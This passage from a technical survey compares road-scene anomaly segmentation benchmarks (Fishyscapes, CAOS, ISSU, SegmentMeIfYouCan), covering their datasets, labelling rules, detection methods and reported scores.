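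The annotators outlined the obstacles precisely but the road only roughly. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes labels that distinguish individual obstacles but sort everything else into three groups: drivable area, area outside the region of interest, and the recording car. These labels are enough to test whether a detector can tell a box from asphalt, but not to count false alarms on houses and trees, because they don't separate buildings from objects that Cityscapes has no class for.

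WildDash, which Zendel, Honauer and colleagues published in 2018, collects difficult scenes from many parts of the world, mainly to test segmentation accuracy. It was the only earlier benchmark Blum and colleagues knew of that reported uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples. Those examples were a small set of images that were outliers as a whole, like the beach pictures mentioned earlier. A detector can reject such images with a single score for each, but it also has to locate an object like a suitcase on the road, which covers a small part of an otherwise ordinary image.

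### Static: objects from a public dataset

For the first of the three Fishyscapes sets, called Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs, into Cityscapes validation images. They made the images as follows:

1. They cut out objects from 12 classes that Cityscapes does not have: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. They dropped objects that were very small or cut off by the edge of the photograph.
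2. They gave each object a random size and position, but never on the recording car. Mammals were more likely to land in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half.
3. They adjusted the object to look more like the rest of the image, but did not adapt its shadows or lighting, which would have required a 3D model.
4. They added synthetic fog to the street scene in some of the images.

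The fog is meant to prevent cheating. The Cityscapes images are public, so a program could store them, subtract the matching original from each test image and mark whatever is left. Fog changes the street as well, so subtraction no longer isolates the object.

Static has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images. The two sets use different objects, so that nobody can learn both the pasting method and the test objects. Unknown objects cover about 2.4% of the scored pixels, or roughly 45,000 per image, which is the area of a square about 210 pixels wide. The street scenes come from the Cityscapes validation set, which has only 500 images, so many of them must appear more than once.

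### Web: objects that are new each time

The second set, Web, also consists of objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, but a script finds the objects on the internet. It uses a list of keywords to search for recently uploaded images with a transparent background, so the objects don't need to be cut out. People only remove unsuitable results, such as pictures with decorative borders. Blum and colleagues planned to renew the set every three months, but the intervals grew longer, with editions in March, June and September 2019 and in January and October 2020. The team keeps all Web images private, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

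### Lost and Found: real objects with new labels

The third set, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, is a relabelled selection from LostAndFound. Blum and colleagues marked every pixel as unknown object, known class or void, so that false alarms on buildings and trees count. They removed sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because both belong to known classes. They also removed images without objects and thinned out the repetitive video, labelling at least every sixth frame. SegmentMeIfYouCan later made its own selection, LostAndFound-NoKnown, which also leaves out hazards from known classes.

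The set has 100 public images and 275 hidden ones, taken at different locations. The public download, *Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set* (2019), is smaller than one megabyte because it holds only the new labels. Users get the photographs from the original dataset.

LostAndFound was recorded with the same camera as Cityscapes but in different places (small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks). Its objects are much smaller than the pasted ones, and unknown pixels make up only about 0.3% of the scored area. A method's scores on Static and on Lost and Found can therefore differ for at least three reasons: the pasting, the size of the objects, and the unfamiliar streets.

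### Why the team runs the programs itself

In many benchmarks, participants download the test images and upload their predictions. A detector trained on those images could score well without generalizing to others, so Blum and colleagues kept the test images hidden, asked participants to submit an executable program, and ran it on the images.

Running the programs also lets the team test old submissions on new objects. Each Web edition contains images that were not online when the developers finished their methods. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) explains that a method gets a score only on editions crawled after its submission. A method from 2020 therefore has no score for 2019, and comparisons between early and late methods have to use the two fixed sets.

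The fixed sets are less protected because Pascal VOC and the original LostAndFound images are public, so a developer could train on the same kinds of objects without seeing the hidden labels. The team asked participants to use the validation images only for tuning, and later required them to declare any unknown objects used in training.

### The void classifier and the Dirichlet network

Blum and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability, softmax entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, and adapted several other methods to segmentation. Two of these learn from Cityscapes void pixels, which stand in for unknown objects.

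The void classifier is the network trained with void as a twentieth class, and its score for that class is the OOD score. The void regions of Cityscapes contain things like bags, wheelchairs, animals, mountains and the backs of signs, so the training data includes a few objects of the kind the network later has to detect. A variant without an extra class trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes at each void pixel. It did worse on all four test sets, but lowered mIoU only from 80.3% to 79.0%.

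The Dirichlet network follows an idea that Malinin and Gales proposed for classifying whole images. An ordinary network outputs one set of class probabilities per pixel. A Dirichlet distribution instead says how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. With $z_k$ as the raw output for class $k$, the network's outputs define

$$\alpha_k = \exp(z_k), \qquad \text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}.$$

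The average of this distribution is exactly the softmax output. The total size of the $\alpha_k$ adds information that softmax discards, as three cases with three classes show:

| $\alpha$ | Average probabilities | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (98, 1, 1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | almost certainly the first class |
| (30, 30, 30) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | a familiar kind of pixel that could be any of the three |
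| (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | every set of probabilities is equally plausible |

Softmax entropy is the same in the last two rows, but the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is the OOD score, is higher in the last row. The method of Kim and colleagues uses the two-class version of this distribution, the Beta distribution.

The training objective has one term that pushes known pixels towards a sharp distribution, with $\alpha$ about 99 for the correct class, a second that pushes void pixels towards the flat one, and a third that is the usual classification loss. Training was often unstable, so Blum and colleagues had to cut the weight of the first two terms to a tenth and start from a network that could already segment streets.

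### Learned embedding density

The third method leaves the segmentation network unchanged. At each layer, the network represents every small region of the image as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Unknown objects should produce embeddings that are rare in the training images, so Blum and colleagues estimated how common each embedding is in those images.

A simple way is to store training embeddings and look up the nearest neighbours of each new one. This is the density score that beat softmax entropy on pasted objects in the earlier comparison. It is slow, because one layer of one image requires more than 10,000 searches. The learned version replaces the stored embeddings with a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes an invertible function $g$. Training shapes $g$ so that embeddings $e$ from ordinary streets turn into points that follow a standard normal distribution. The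 negative log-likelihood of an embedding is then

$$N(e) = -\log p_{\text{normal}}\bigl(g(e)\bigr) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial e}\right|.$$

The second term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $e$. Suppose a layer had a single feature whose training values were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The flow would learn to halve each value. A typical value of 0 would score 1.6, and an unusual value of 8 would score 9.6.

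Scores from different layers have different scales, so Blum and colleagues subtracted each layer's average training score, which is 2.1 in the example. They then took the minimum score across layers, which flags a pixel only if its embedding is rare in every layer. They also tried a weighted average, with weights learned from validation images that contain unknown objects.

### The results of 2019

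The table gives average precision for the main methods and mIoU on Cityscapes, all in per cent.

| Method | Lost and Found | Static | Web, March | Web, June | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 80.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 80.3 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 9.8 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 73.8 |
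| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 70.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 3.5 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 80.3 |
| Learned density, minimum over layers | 4.3 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 80.3 |

Maximum softmax probability is a poor detector on both sets. Its AP falls from 12.9% on pasted objects to 1.8% on the real objects in Lost and Found, but most of that drop probably comes from the real objects being smaller, which lowers the chance level. Both results are five to six times chance, and FPR95, which does not depend on the share of unknown pixels, is only slightly worse on Lost and Found (44.8% against 39.8%). The lower AP on real images therefore does not show that pasted objects are easier to find.

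Learned density had the best AP on Static, but its FPR95 rose from 17.4% there to 47.2% on Lost and Found, where it did worse than softmax. The objects in Lost and Found are small, but having fewer unknown pixels does not by itself raise FPR95. Either the method had relied on traces of pasting in Static, or it scored the unfamiliar streets in Lost and Found as being as unusual as the objects on them. Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms, for instance from the void classifier, in streets that looked unlike Cityscapes, and the segmentation network also mislabelled such places. Lost and Found differs from Static in both its objects and its streets, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

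The Dirichlet network had by far the best AP on real objects, and its score maps distinguished the objects from merely unfamiliar surroundings. Blum and colleagues read this as support for treating distributional uncertainty as a separate kind of uncertainty. But the evidence is thin, because the network's FPR95 was 47.4% on Lost and Found, 84.6% on Static and 93.6% on the March edition of Web, and random scores would get 95%. The network clearly detected some objects but scored others no higher than the street around them.

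The methods that required retraining also segmented less accurately, which Blum and colleagues describe as a trade-off. The void classifier lost almost ten points of mIoU, which would affect every ordinary drive in exchange for better detection of rare objects. The loss for MC dropout is harder to interpret. Mukhoti and Gal lost only one point when they added dropout, while the Fishyscapes version scored 6.5 points lower than a network with a different feature extractor. Some of that difference is probably due to the feature extractor rather than dropout.

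### When the pasting improved

The two Web editions of 2019 are a better test of whether detectors respond to pasting. In June, Blum and colleagues shifted each object's colours towards those of the street image, added blur for motion and distance, and imitated the glow of overexposed areas. The AP of learned density fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, and its FPR95 rose from 9.3% to 47.1%.

The June edition also had new objects, but they were probably not harder to find, since softmax scored the same as in March and the void classifier, MC dropout and the Dirichlet network all improved. Only the methods based on embeddings got worse, in every variant. This is probably because a density score reacts to anything rare in the training images, including wrong colours or an object too sharp for its distance, whatever the object is. Roughly half of the method's AP in March therefore seems to have depended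 on poor pasting.

This does not prove that the June images were free of traces. In January 2020 the team added a control by also pasting in known objects, such as cars and people cut out of Cityscapes training images. A detector that reacts to pasting should flag these too and lose precision. The embedding methods were unaffected, and the team concluded that the June changes had fixed the problem. The control is good but imperfect, because the team did not adjust the colours of the known objects or place them at random, so a detector that had learned to recognise the colour adjustment would still pass.

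The improvements were apparently never applied to the hidden part of Static. The best embedding density score there was still 62.1% in November 2020, the same as in 2019, so methods may still rank high on Static partly by detecting the pasting. The public validation images did change. The pytorch-ood library offers them in three versions, which *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes* describes as not blended, slightly blended and well blended. Published results on these images are hard to interpret unless the version is given.

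### Later methods and changed conclusions

By November 2020, other groups had submitted stronger methods. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, which Di Biase wrote with three of the designers of Fishyscapes, lists these results in per cent, with AP for the best variant of each method:

| Method | Lost and Found | Static | Web, October 2020 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | 4.7 | 62.1 | 29.2 | 80.3 |
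| MC dropout | 9.8 | 48.7 | 35.8 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 70.5 |
| Outlier head | 30.9 | 84.0 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| SynBoost | 43.2 | 72.6 | 61.3 | 83.5 |

The paper introduces SynBoost, a method that uses three networks. The first segments the image, and the second generates a new street image from the resulting label map alone. If the first network labelled a mattress "road", the generated image shows road there, so it differs from the original where the mattress is. The third network compares the two images, using softmax entropy and similar maps to focus the comparison. The final score is a weighted average of the third network's output and those maps.

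SynBoost leaves the segmentation network unchanged, so it does not lower mIoU. (Its 83.5% is higher than 80.3% because it starts from a different segmentation network.) *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* concludes that good detection does not have to make segmentation worse. It can take longer, however, and a car needs the warning in time to brake. When the Fishyscapes team measured running times, methods that added further processing to the segmentation network took up to a hundred times as long as those that ran it once.

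The outlier head is an extra output trained to separate street images from stand-in unknown objects, a form of outlier exposure. It was the best method on both pasted sets. By December 2021, a version of this approach had reached an AP of 96.8% and an FPR95 of 0.3% on Static, according to Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS Static*. On the real objects in Lost and Found, the same method had an AP of 31.3% and an FPR95 of 19.0%, according to Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS LAF*. One plausible reason that Static was nearly solved by then while Lost and Found was not is that developers often paste the stand-in objects into their training images, which makes those images look much more like the Static test images than like photos of a box on a real road.

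These submissions changed the team's conclusions. In 2019, Blum and colleagues found that methods trained with stand-in unknown objects did about as well as methods trained without them on most of the datasets, and they called learned density promising for safety-critical use. When they revised the paper for a journal in 2021, they concluded that methods trained on unknown objects were consistently better, even on the newly crawled objects in Web. Their conclusions no longer endorsed learned density. They also suspected that the Dirichlet network had adapted to particular kinds of objects, because its scores varied widely between Web editions.

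The revised paper also distinguishes between using the benchmark to find the best detector of unknown objects, by any method, and using it to test general uncertainty estimates, with detection as a proxy task. A high rank for an outlier head shows that it detects unknown objects well, but it is little evidence about general uncertainty estimates, since the head learned detection directly.

Small differences in rank mean little in either case. When Di Biase and colleagues trained SynBoost five times from different random starting weights, its AP on the public Lost and Found images averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its AP on the hidden test set was 43.2%, so scores from the public and hidden images should not be mixed.

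### Where the leaderboard stands

Sites that collect results from papers seem to mix them. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F* lists an AP of 36.6% on Lost and Found for a method called SML, while Wizwand lists 31.7%. The most likely explanation is that one figure comes from the public images.

With that caution, false alarms have fallen faster than AP has risen. HyperAI lists DenseHybrid with an AP of 43.9% and an FPR95 of 6.2%, and FlowEneDet with 50.2% and 5.2%. SynBoost had almost the same AP as DenseHybrid but an FPR95 of 15.8%. Wizwand's *Fishyscapes Lost & Found* lists 61 results on the test set, with a best FPR95 of 0.81%. If that figure is right, it is far below the void classifier's 22.1%, which was the lowest in 2019. But because only 0.3% of the pixels are unknown, about three quarters of the pixels flagged at the FPR95 threshold would be false alarms.

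It is unclear whether the official leaderboard still accepts programs, or whether the team has renewed the Web objects since October 2020. Without renewal, Web gradually loses its main advantage over the fixed sets, because its objects came from public web pages and a model pretrained on more recent web images may well have seen them.

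## CAOS and ISSU: benchmarks that fix which classes are known

CAOS and ISSU both come with their own training images, so their organisers decide which classes a model learns and can test it on streets much like the ones it trained on. Fishyscapes Lost and Found cannot separate the effect of unknown objects from that of unfamiliar streets.

### StreetHazards: objects rendered into a simulator

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues designed the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark partly in response to Fishyscapes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), they argue that wrong lighting, orientation and edges reveal pasted objects, and that existing tools for spotting doctored photographs can detect these errors.

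The first half of CAOS, StreetHazards, avoids pasting by using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Hendrycks and colleagues put 3D models of foreign objects into a simulated street and rendered the whole scene, so the objects have the same lighting and weather as their surroundings. The 5,125 training images come from three simulated towns, the 1,031 validation images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images from two others. The training images have 11 ordinary street classes, such as road, pedestrian, vehicle and building, and a twelfth class, "background", for everything else. The 250 foreign objects appear only in the test images and include kangaroos, bathtubs, pirate ships and a lunar module.

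Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the objects may be the wrong size or stand in unlikely places. Another problem is that the list of objects includes fire trucks, dump trucks, motorcycles and trailers even though "vehicle" is a known class. A model that confidently labels a fire truck "vehicle" therefore loses points for a sensible answer.

### BDD-Anomaly: ordinary classes withheld from training

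The second half, BDD-Anomaly, consists of real photographs from BDD100K, a dataset of American street scenes. Its segmentation part has 8,000 labelled images and 18 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues moved every image containing a motorcycle, train or bicycle into the test set. The resulting split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. Because the training images contain none of these three classes, they are unknown objects for a model trained on this data.

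Removing whole images matters because if the images are kept and the withheld objects are only marked void, the network still sees those objects throughout training. The same problem makes Cityscapes void pixels awkward to test on. *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022) also removes the images completely.

BDD-Anomaly has two versions, and their scores are not comparable. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses the three-class version described here. The other version withholds only trains and motorcycles and keeps bicycles as a known class. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) credits it to Besnier and colleagues and calls it BDDAnomaly*, with an asterisk. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports 6,688 training images and 361 test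 images for "BDD Anomaly". These are probably the counts for the two-class version, since withholding fewer classes leaves more images for training.

### The first CAOS results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested six OOD scores: maximum softmax probability, MC dropout, the probability of the "background" class, an extra output that learns how far to trust each prediction, an autoencoder, and the maximum logit, which they proposed. The autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce street images and flags whatever it reproduces badly. All results are in per cent.

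| OOD score | StreetHazards AP | StreetHazards FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AP | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.6 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 24.5 |
| MC dropout | 7.5 | 79.4 | 4.3 | 16.6 |
| Background class | 4.5 | 69.0 | 1.1 | 40.1 |
| Learned confidence output | 1.5 | 68.4 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| Autoencoder | 2.2 | 91.7 | 0.7 | 74.1 |
| Maximum logit | 10.6 | 26.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

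Chance-level AP equals the share of pixels that unknown objects cover, which is about 1% in StreetHazards and 0.83% in BDD-Anomaly. The maximum logit reached roughly ten times that level on StreetHazards and six times on BDD-Anomaly. The autoencoder's AP on BDD-Anomaly was not substantially better than chance, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that every method was.

They computed each metric separately for every image and then averaged, because the pixels of the whole test set did not fit in memory. This can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose an unknown object scores 0.5 in a daylight image where the street never exceeds 0.3, and another scores 0.9 in a night image where the street reaches 0.7. Each image then has a perfect FPR95 of zero. But a single threshold low enough to catch the daylight object would also flag part of the ordinary street at night. A car can't choose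 a separate threshold for each image in this way, because it doesn't know where the unknown objects are.

### Why the maximum logit can beat softmax

"Logit" is another word for the raw output $z_k$ that the network computes for class $k$ before softmax. The maximum logit score, also called MaxLogit, is simply

$$s_{\text{ML}} = -\max_k z_k.$$

Softmax looks only at differences between the raw outputs. Adding 5 to all of them changes no probability, but it lowers the MaxLogit score by 5. MaxLogit therefore keeps information about how strongly the network responded to the pixel at all. Three pixels with three classes (road, sidewalk and car) show why this can help:

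| Pixel | Raw outputs | Softmax score $1 - \max p$ | MaxLogit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | (12, 2, 0) | 0.00 | −12 |
| Border of road and sidewalk | (10, 10, 0) | 0.50 | −10 |
| Unknown object | (3, 1, 0) | 0.16 | −3 |

The softmax score ranks the border pixel as the most anomalous because two classes have similarly high logits there. MaxLogit picks out the unknown object instead, because all its class logits are low.

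In street scenes, MaxLogit still produced many false alarms at borders, though fewer than softmax. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this may be because the output for "sidewalk" rises as the output for "road" falls across the border between them, so the larger of the two can stay high.

MaxLogit was originally meant for photo collections with hundreds of classes, where softmax spreads probability over many similar classes and can make a familiar object look uncertain. It raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, with its 365 kinds of scene, but by only 0.14 points on a small ten-class dataset. CAOS has at most 18 classes, so the border effect is the more likely reason for the gain there.

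MaxLogit is a good baseline because it needs no retraining and no extra runs. But it relies on unknown objects producing small raw outputs. If a tiger produces a large raw output for "person", both scores miss it.

### Does a withheld bicycle resemble a real surprise?

Chan and colleagues list several objections to CAOS. In the half made up of real images, they found labelling mistakes and only three kinds of unknown object. All the test labels are public, so developers can tune their methods to these objects. CAOS also had no public leaderboard, and they consider the simulated half unrepresentative of real roads.

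Hendrycks and colleagues count 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains in BDD100K. If the test images have similar proportions, nearly 99% of the unknown objects are bicycles or motorcycles, so they are even less varied than three classes would suggest.

A detector that finds a withheld everyday class, such as bicycles, may still miss an unusual object, such as a mattress. Bicycles on a street have the expected size and are usually in expected places, often with a rider. Any real driving system would be trained to recognize bicycles, and the network may have been trained on general photographs of them before its street training. Withholding a class can also remove examples of related classes. Most riders sit on a bicycle or a motorcycle, so removing images of those vehicles must also remove most examples of "rider", which is a standard street class. If a detector then flags riders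 in the test images, those detections count as false alarms even though the training images contained few riders.

The design still has advantages. The images show real, unstaged scenes, so the objects carry no traces of pasting. Both the known and the withheld classes are already labeled. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that three categories still contain many individual objects, whereas the original LostAndFound dataset has only nine objects that are truly unseen at test time. Chan and colleagues list 810 different scenes for BDD-Anomaly, including snow, rain and night, against 12 for the public part of Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

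*GOSS* (2022) applies the same method to Cityscapes and COCO-Stuff, a large collection of everyday photographs, dividing each dataset's classes into known and unknown. It argues that datasets such as StreetHazards show unknown objects separately, while dividing existing labels leaves several unknown things side by side, as in natural images.

On balance, BDD-Anomaly is a reasonable controlled experiment for comparing methods. It is weak evidence about how often a car would miss real debris.

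StreetHazards remains more convincing as a hard test than as a realistic one. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025), the paper that introduced ISSU, gives the best results by any method as an AP of 58.1% and an FPR95 of 13.0% on StreetHazards, compared with 96.8% and 0.3% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static. The gap fits the claim that rendered objects are harder to find than pasted ones, although fewer groups may have tried StreetHazards. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) still used StreetHazards to test open-set semantic segmentation, which labels known classes and marks unknown objects in the same output.

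### ISSU: Indian roads with both kinds of label

ISSU applies the open-set idea to real unknown objects. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, assembled it from existing recordings of Indian roads, where traffic is dense and many things lie on or beside the carriageway. It has three parts:

- a training set of 3,436 images, with another 762 for validation
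- a static test set of 980 images from the same sources
- a temporal test set of 103 short video clips from a consumer dashcam, with labels on 1,140 of their 21,118 frames.

Annotators looked for unknown objects that lay within two metres of the road and could damage a vehicle or force it to swerve. Images with such objects went into the static test set and the rest into training, much as in BDD-Anomaly. The objects include tyres, water tanks, animals, traffic cones, heaps of sand and deep potholes. Every test image also has labels for the 19 Cityscapes classes. Laskar and colleagues call ISSU the first real-world dataset with defined test sets and both kinds of label. BDD-Anomaly arguably had these earlier, but its unknown objects are everyday classes held out of training.

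Some of the labelling rules limit what the scores measure. Auto-rickshaws fit none of the 19 classes, but they are so common on Indian roads that the annotators marked them void. This avoids deciding whether a rickshaw is a car, but it also means that ISSU does not measure how models handle rickshaws. Unknown objects more than two metres from the road are also void, in both the training and test images. A model trained on ISSU may therefore have seen unlabelled cows in the distance before it is tested on detecting one on the road.

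ISSU scores the detection of unknown objects in two ways. The "road anomaly" test covers every pixel that is not void, so false alarms on people and buildings count. The "road obstacle" test covers only the road and the unknown objects, so it leaves out cars and pedestrians on the road, which a full obstacle test would include.

### Open-IoU: known and unknown in one measure

Ordinary IoU leaves out unknown pixels, and AP doesn't measure whether known classes are labeled correctly. ISSU uses open-IoU, a measure from Grcić and Šegvić, to evaluate unknown detection and known-class labels together. A threshold on the OOD score determines which pixels are labeled "unknown", and the rest keep their predicted class. Open-IoU applies the ordinary IoU formula to each known class, but its false positives also include unknown pixels that kept that class's label, and its false negatives include pixels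 of the class that the detector wrongly flagged as unknown. The final score is the mean over the known classes.

Suppose an image has 1,000 road pixels, of which the model labels 950 correctly, and a mattress of 100 pixels that it also labels "road". Ordinary IoU for road is 95%, because the mattress does not count. Open-IoU depends on the detector:

| Detector | Correct road pixels left | Mattress pixels labelled road | Open-IoU for road |
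|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 950 | 100 | 950 / 1,100 = 86.4% |
| Catches 95 mattress pixels, flags 50 correct road pixels | 900 | 5 | 900 / 1,005 = 89.6% |
| Catches 95 mattress pixels, flags 500 correct road pixels | 450 | 5 | 450 / 1,005 = 44.8% |

Open-IoU depends heavily on the threshold, so Laskar and colleagues report it at two settings, one where the detector catches 95% of unknown pixels and one where it wrongly flags 5% of known pixels. They warn that a detector can make open-IoU equal to IoU by flagging nothing. Under the definition above, the two would not be exactly equal, because missed unknown pixels still count against the class they are assigned. But unknown objects cover only about 2% of the static test images, so this penalty is small, and readers need the detection rates to interpret open-IoU.

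### How much unfamiliar streets cost

Because ISSU has its own training set, researchers can train the same method once on ISSU and once on Cityscapes, then test both versions on the same images. The table gives results, in per cent, for three methods on the static road anomaly test. RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, a network that proposes whole regions and classifies each one. Both used stand-in unknown objects in training. PixOOD scores small patches separately, using features from a large pretrained network.

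| Method | Trained on | AP | FPR95 | IoU | Open-IoU, 95% caught | Open-IoU, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | ISSU | 79.1 | 3.9 | 72.9 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
| RbA | Cityscapes | 56.4 | 80.7 | 57.5 | 11.9 | 55.1 |
| UNO | ISSU | 71.4 | 3.0 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| UNO | Cityscapes | 55.5 | 92.9 | 68.1 | 12.0 | 65.6 |
| PixOOD | ISSU | 20.3 | 39.4 | 65.8 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 11.4 | 73.7 | 56.3 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

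When the training streets changed, UNO lost less than six points of IoU and about 16 points of AP, but its FPR95 rose from an excellent level to a useless one. This supports the suspicion that unfamiliar streets are part of what makes Fishyscapes Lost and Found difficult.

The FPR95 figures overstate the collapse. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Cityscapes version of UNO still caught 79% of the unknown pixels, compared with 97% for the ISSU version. The supplement shows that UNO and RbA reach about 80% at a false positive rate of 15% or less, and that lowering the threshold further adds almost no detections until most of the image is flagged. So most of the unknown pixels remained easy to find, but the hardest fifth got lower anomaly scores than most pixels of known classes.

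These differences slightly overstate the effect of domain shift, because a model trained on Cityscapes has learned somewhat different class definitions. ISSU labels the drivable verge as road and does not label traffic cones as traffic signs.

The shift matters much less on the road surface, at least for PixOOD. Its AP on the static road obstacle test was 93.1% after training on ISSU and 92.3% after training on Cityscapes, presumably because asphalt looks similar in both countries. RbA, however, fell from 95.8% to 76.1%. The two tests use the same images and objects, so PixOOD's jump from 20.3% to 93.1% between them shows how much the score depends on which pixels are counted.

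RbA trained on ISSU also did worse with a different camera, with an AP of 79.1% on the static images and 37.7% on the dashcam clips. The clips also have smaller shares of unknown pixels and more scenes in poor light, so the camera is not the only cause of the drop. Within the static set, rain, fog and darkness raised RbA's FPR95 from 3.4% to 74.4%, though only 132 of the images show these conditions. The published low-light results for UNO on that set match those of another method, EAM, to the second decimal place in all three metrics, probably because of a copying error.

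### SAFe and the results of 2026

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) applies the density idea from Fishyscapes to much stronger features, taken from DINOv3, a pair of networks trained on unlabeled images. It trains normalizing flows to estimate how common each feature is within each known class, then averages the scores over regions proposed by SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model. Finally, it uses SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest score in the image.

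The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| ISSU test | Trained on ISSU | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Road obstacle, static | 95.8 and 1.5 | 93.8 and 1.7 |
| Road obstacle, video | 87.4 and 4.4 | 85.8 and 4.8 |
| Road anomaly, static | 58.8 and 17.7 | 32.1 and 16.9 |
| Road anomaly, video | 54.2 and 19.0 | 28.7 and 20.4 |

On the road surface, SAFe performs almost as well when the training streets change. After Cityscapes training, its FPR95 on the static road anomaly test is 16.9%, far below the next best result in the comparison, 64.9%. But its AP on that test is well below RbA's 56.4%, so which method is better again depends on the metric.

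SAFe's weak point is open-set segmentation. Delić and colleagues call it a viable alternative for this task, but after training on ISSU it had the lowest static open-IoU of the seven methods compared, at both thresholds. With 95% of unknown pixels caught, it scored 23.7%, against 68.4% for UNO. The method's last step, which suppresses the five large background classes, may explain part of this gap. It pushes nearly all false alarms onto the other classes, such as people, vehicles and signs, and each of these counts as much as road in the mean. This step could also hide potholes, which ISSU treats as unknown objects, if SAM3 includes them in the road.

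SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and the SAM3 step takes three quarters of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in 7.7 seconds.

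## SegmentMeIfYouCan: unknown objects and road obstacles scored by region

SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Chan and colleagues released in 2021, scores connected regions as well as pixels, so that a small crate counts as much as a large trailer in the region scores. The benchmark has two tracks with separate images and rankings, one for unknown objects anywhere in the scene and one for obstacles on the road.

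### The images and their labels

The anomaly track uses RoadAnomaly21, a set of 100 photographs from the web, each of a different place. The unknown objects are all animals in 59 images and all vehicles, such as jet skis and carriages, in 23. Seven images contain both, and 11 show other things, such as cones and tents. The largest unknown region covers more than a third of its image.

The obstacle track uses RoadObstacle21, 327 photographs that the team took in Switzerland and Germany after placing objects on the road. The third dataset in the table, LostAndFound-NoKnown, is a cleaned version of an older test set.

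| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 327 | 1,043 |
| Scenes | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| Object types | 26 | 31 | 7 |
| Separate regions to find | 262 | 388 | 1,709 |
| Share of all pixels to find | 13.83% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Share of all pixels scored | 96.0% | 39.2% | 15.4% |

Chan and colleagues list night among the conditions in RoadObstacle21, but their breakdown by road surface divides all 327 images among seven other settings. The night scenes therefore seem to be among the 85 extra images they excluded from the main scores.

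SegmentMeIfYouCan added the obstacle track partly because fuzzy class boundaries and the void regions of Cityscapes make "unknown" hard to define. In this track, anything on the road that isn't drivable surface counts as an obstacle. The anomaly track still contains some doubtful cases, such as rickshaws, and treats them as unknown.

For the anomaly track, annotators labelled the main objects as unknown if they fit none of the 19 Cityscapes class definitions. They marked unfamiliar things in the background, such as mountains, water and street lights, as void. In *Segment Me If You Can*, Chan, Lis and colleagues show a horse-drawn carriage as an example. The carriage and its horses are unknown. The parasols behind it and the gaps in its frame are void, so flagging the parasols does not affect a detector's score.

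In the obstacle track, drivable surface counts as "not obstacle" even where things such as cracks or wet leaves make it look odd. Any object surrounded by road in the image is an obstacle, and everything beyond the road is void. At least three people reviewed each labelled image in both tracks.

The test images are public but the labels are not, and participants upload their predictions. A participant could label the images by hand and tune a method on them, so the test set is less protected than in Fishyscapes, where the team runs the submitted programs itself.

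Only 10 anomaly images and 30 obstacle images have public labels, according to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.smiyc*. Scores on these images are weak predictors of scores on the hidden test set. For example, maximum softmax probability reached an AP of 43.4% on the 30 public obstacle images but 15.7% on the 327 test images.

### LostAndFound-NoKnown

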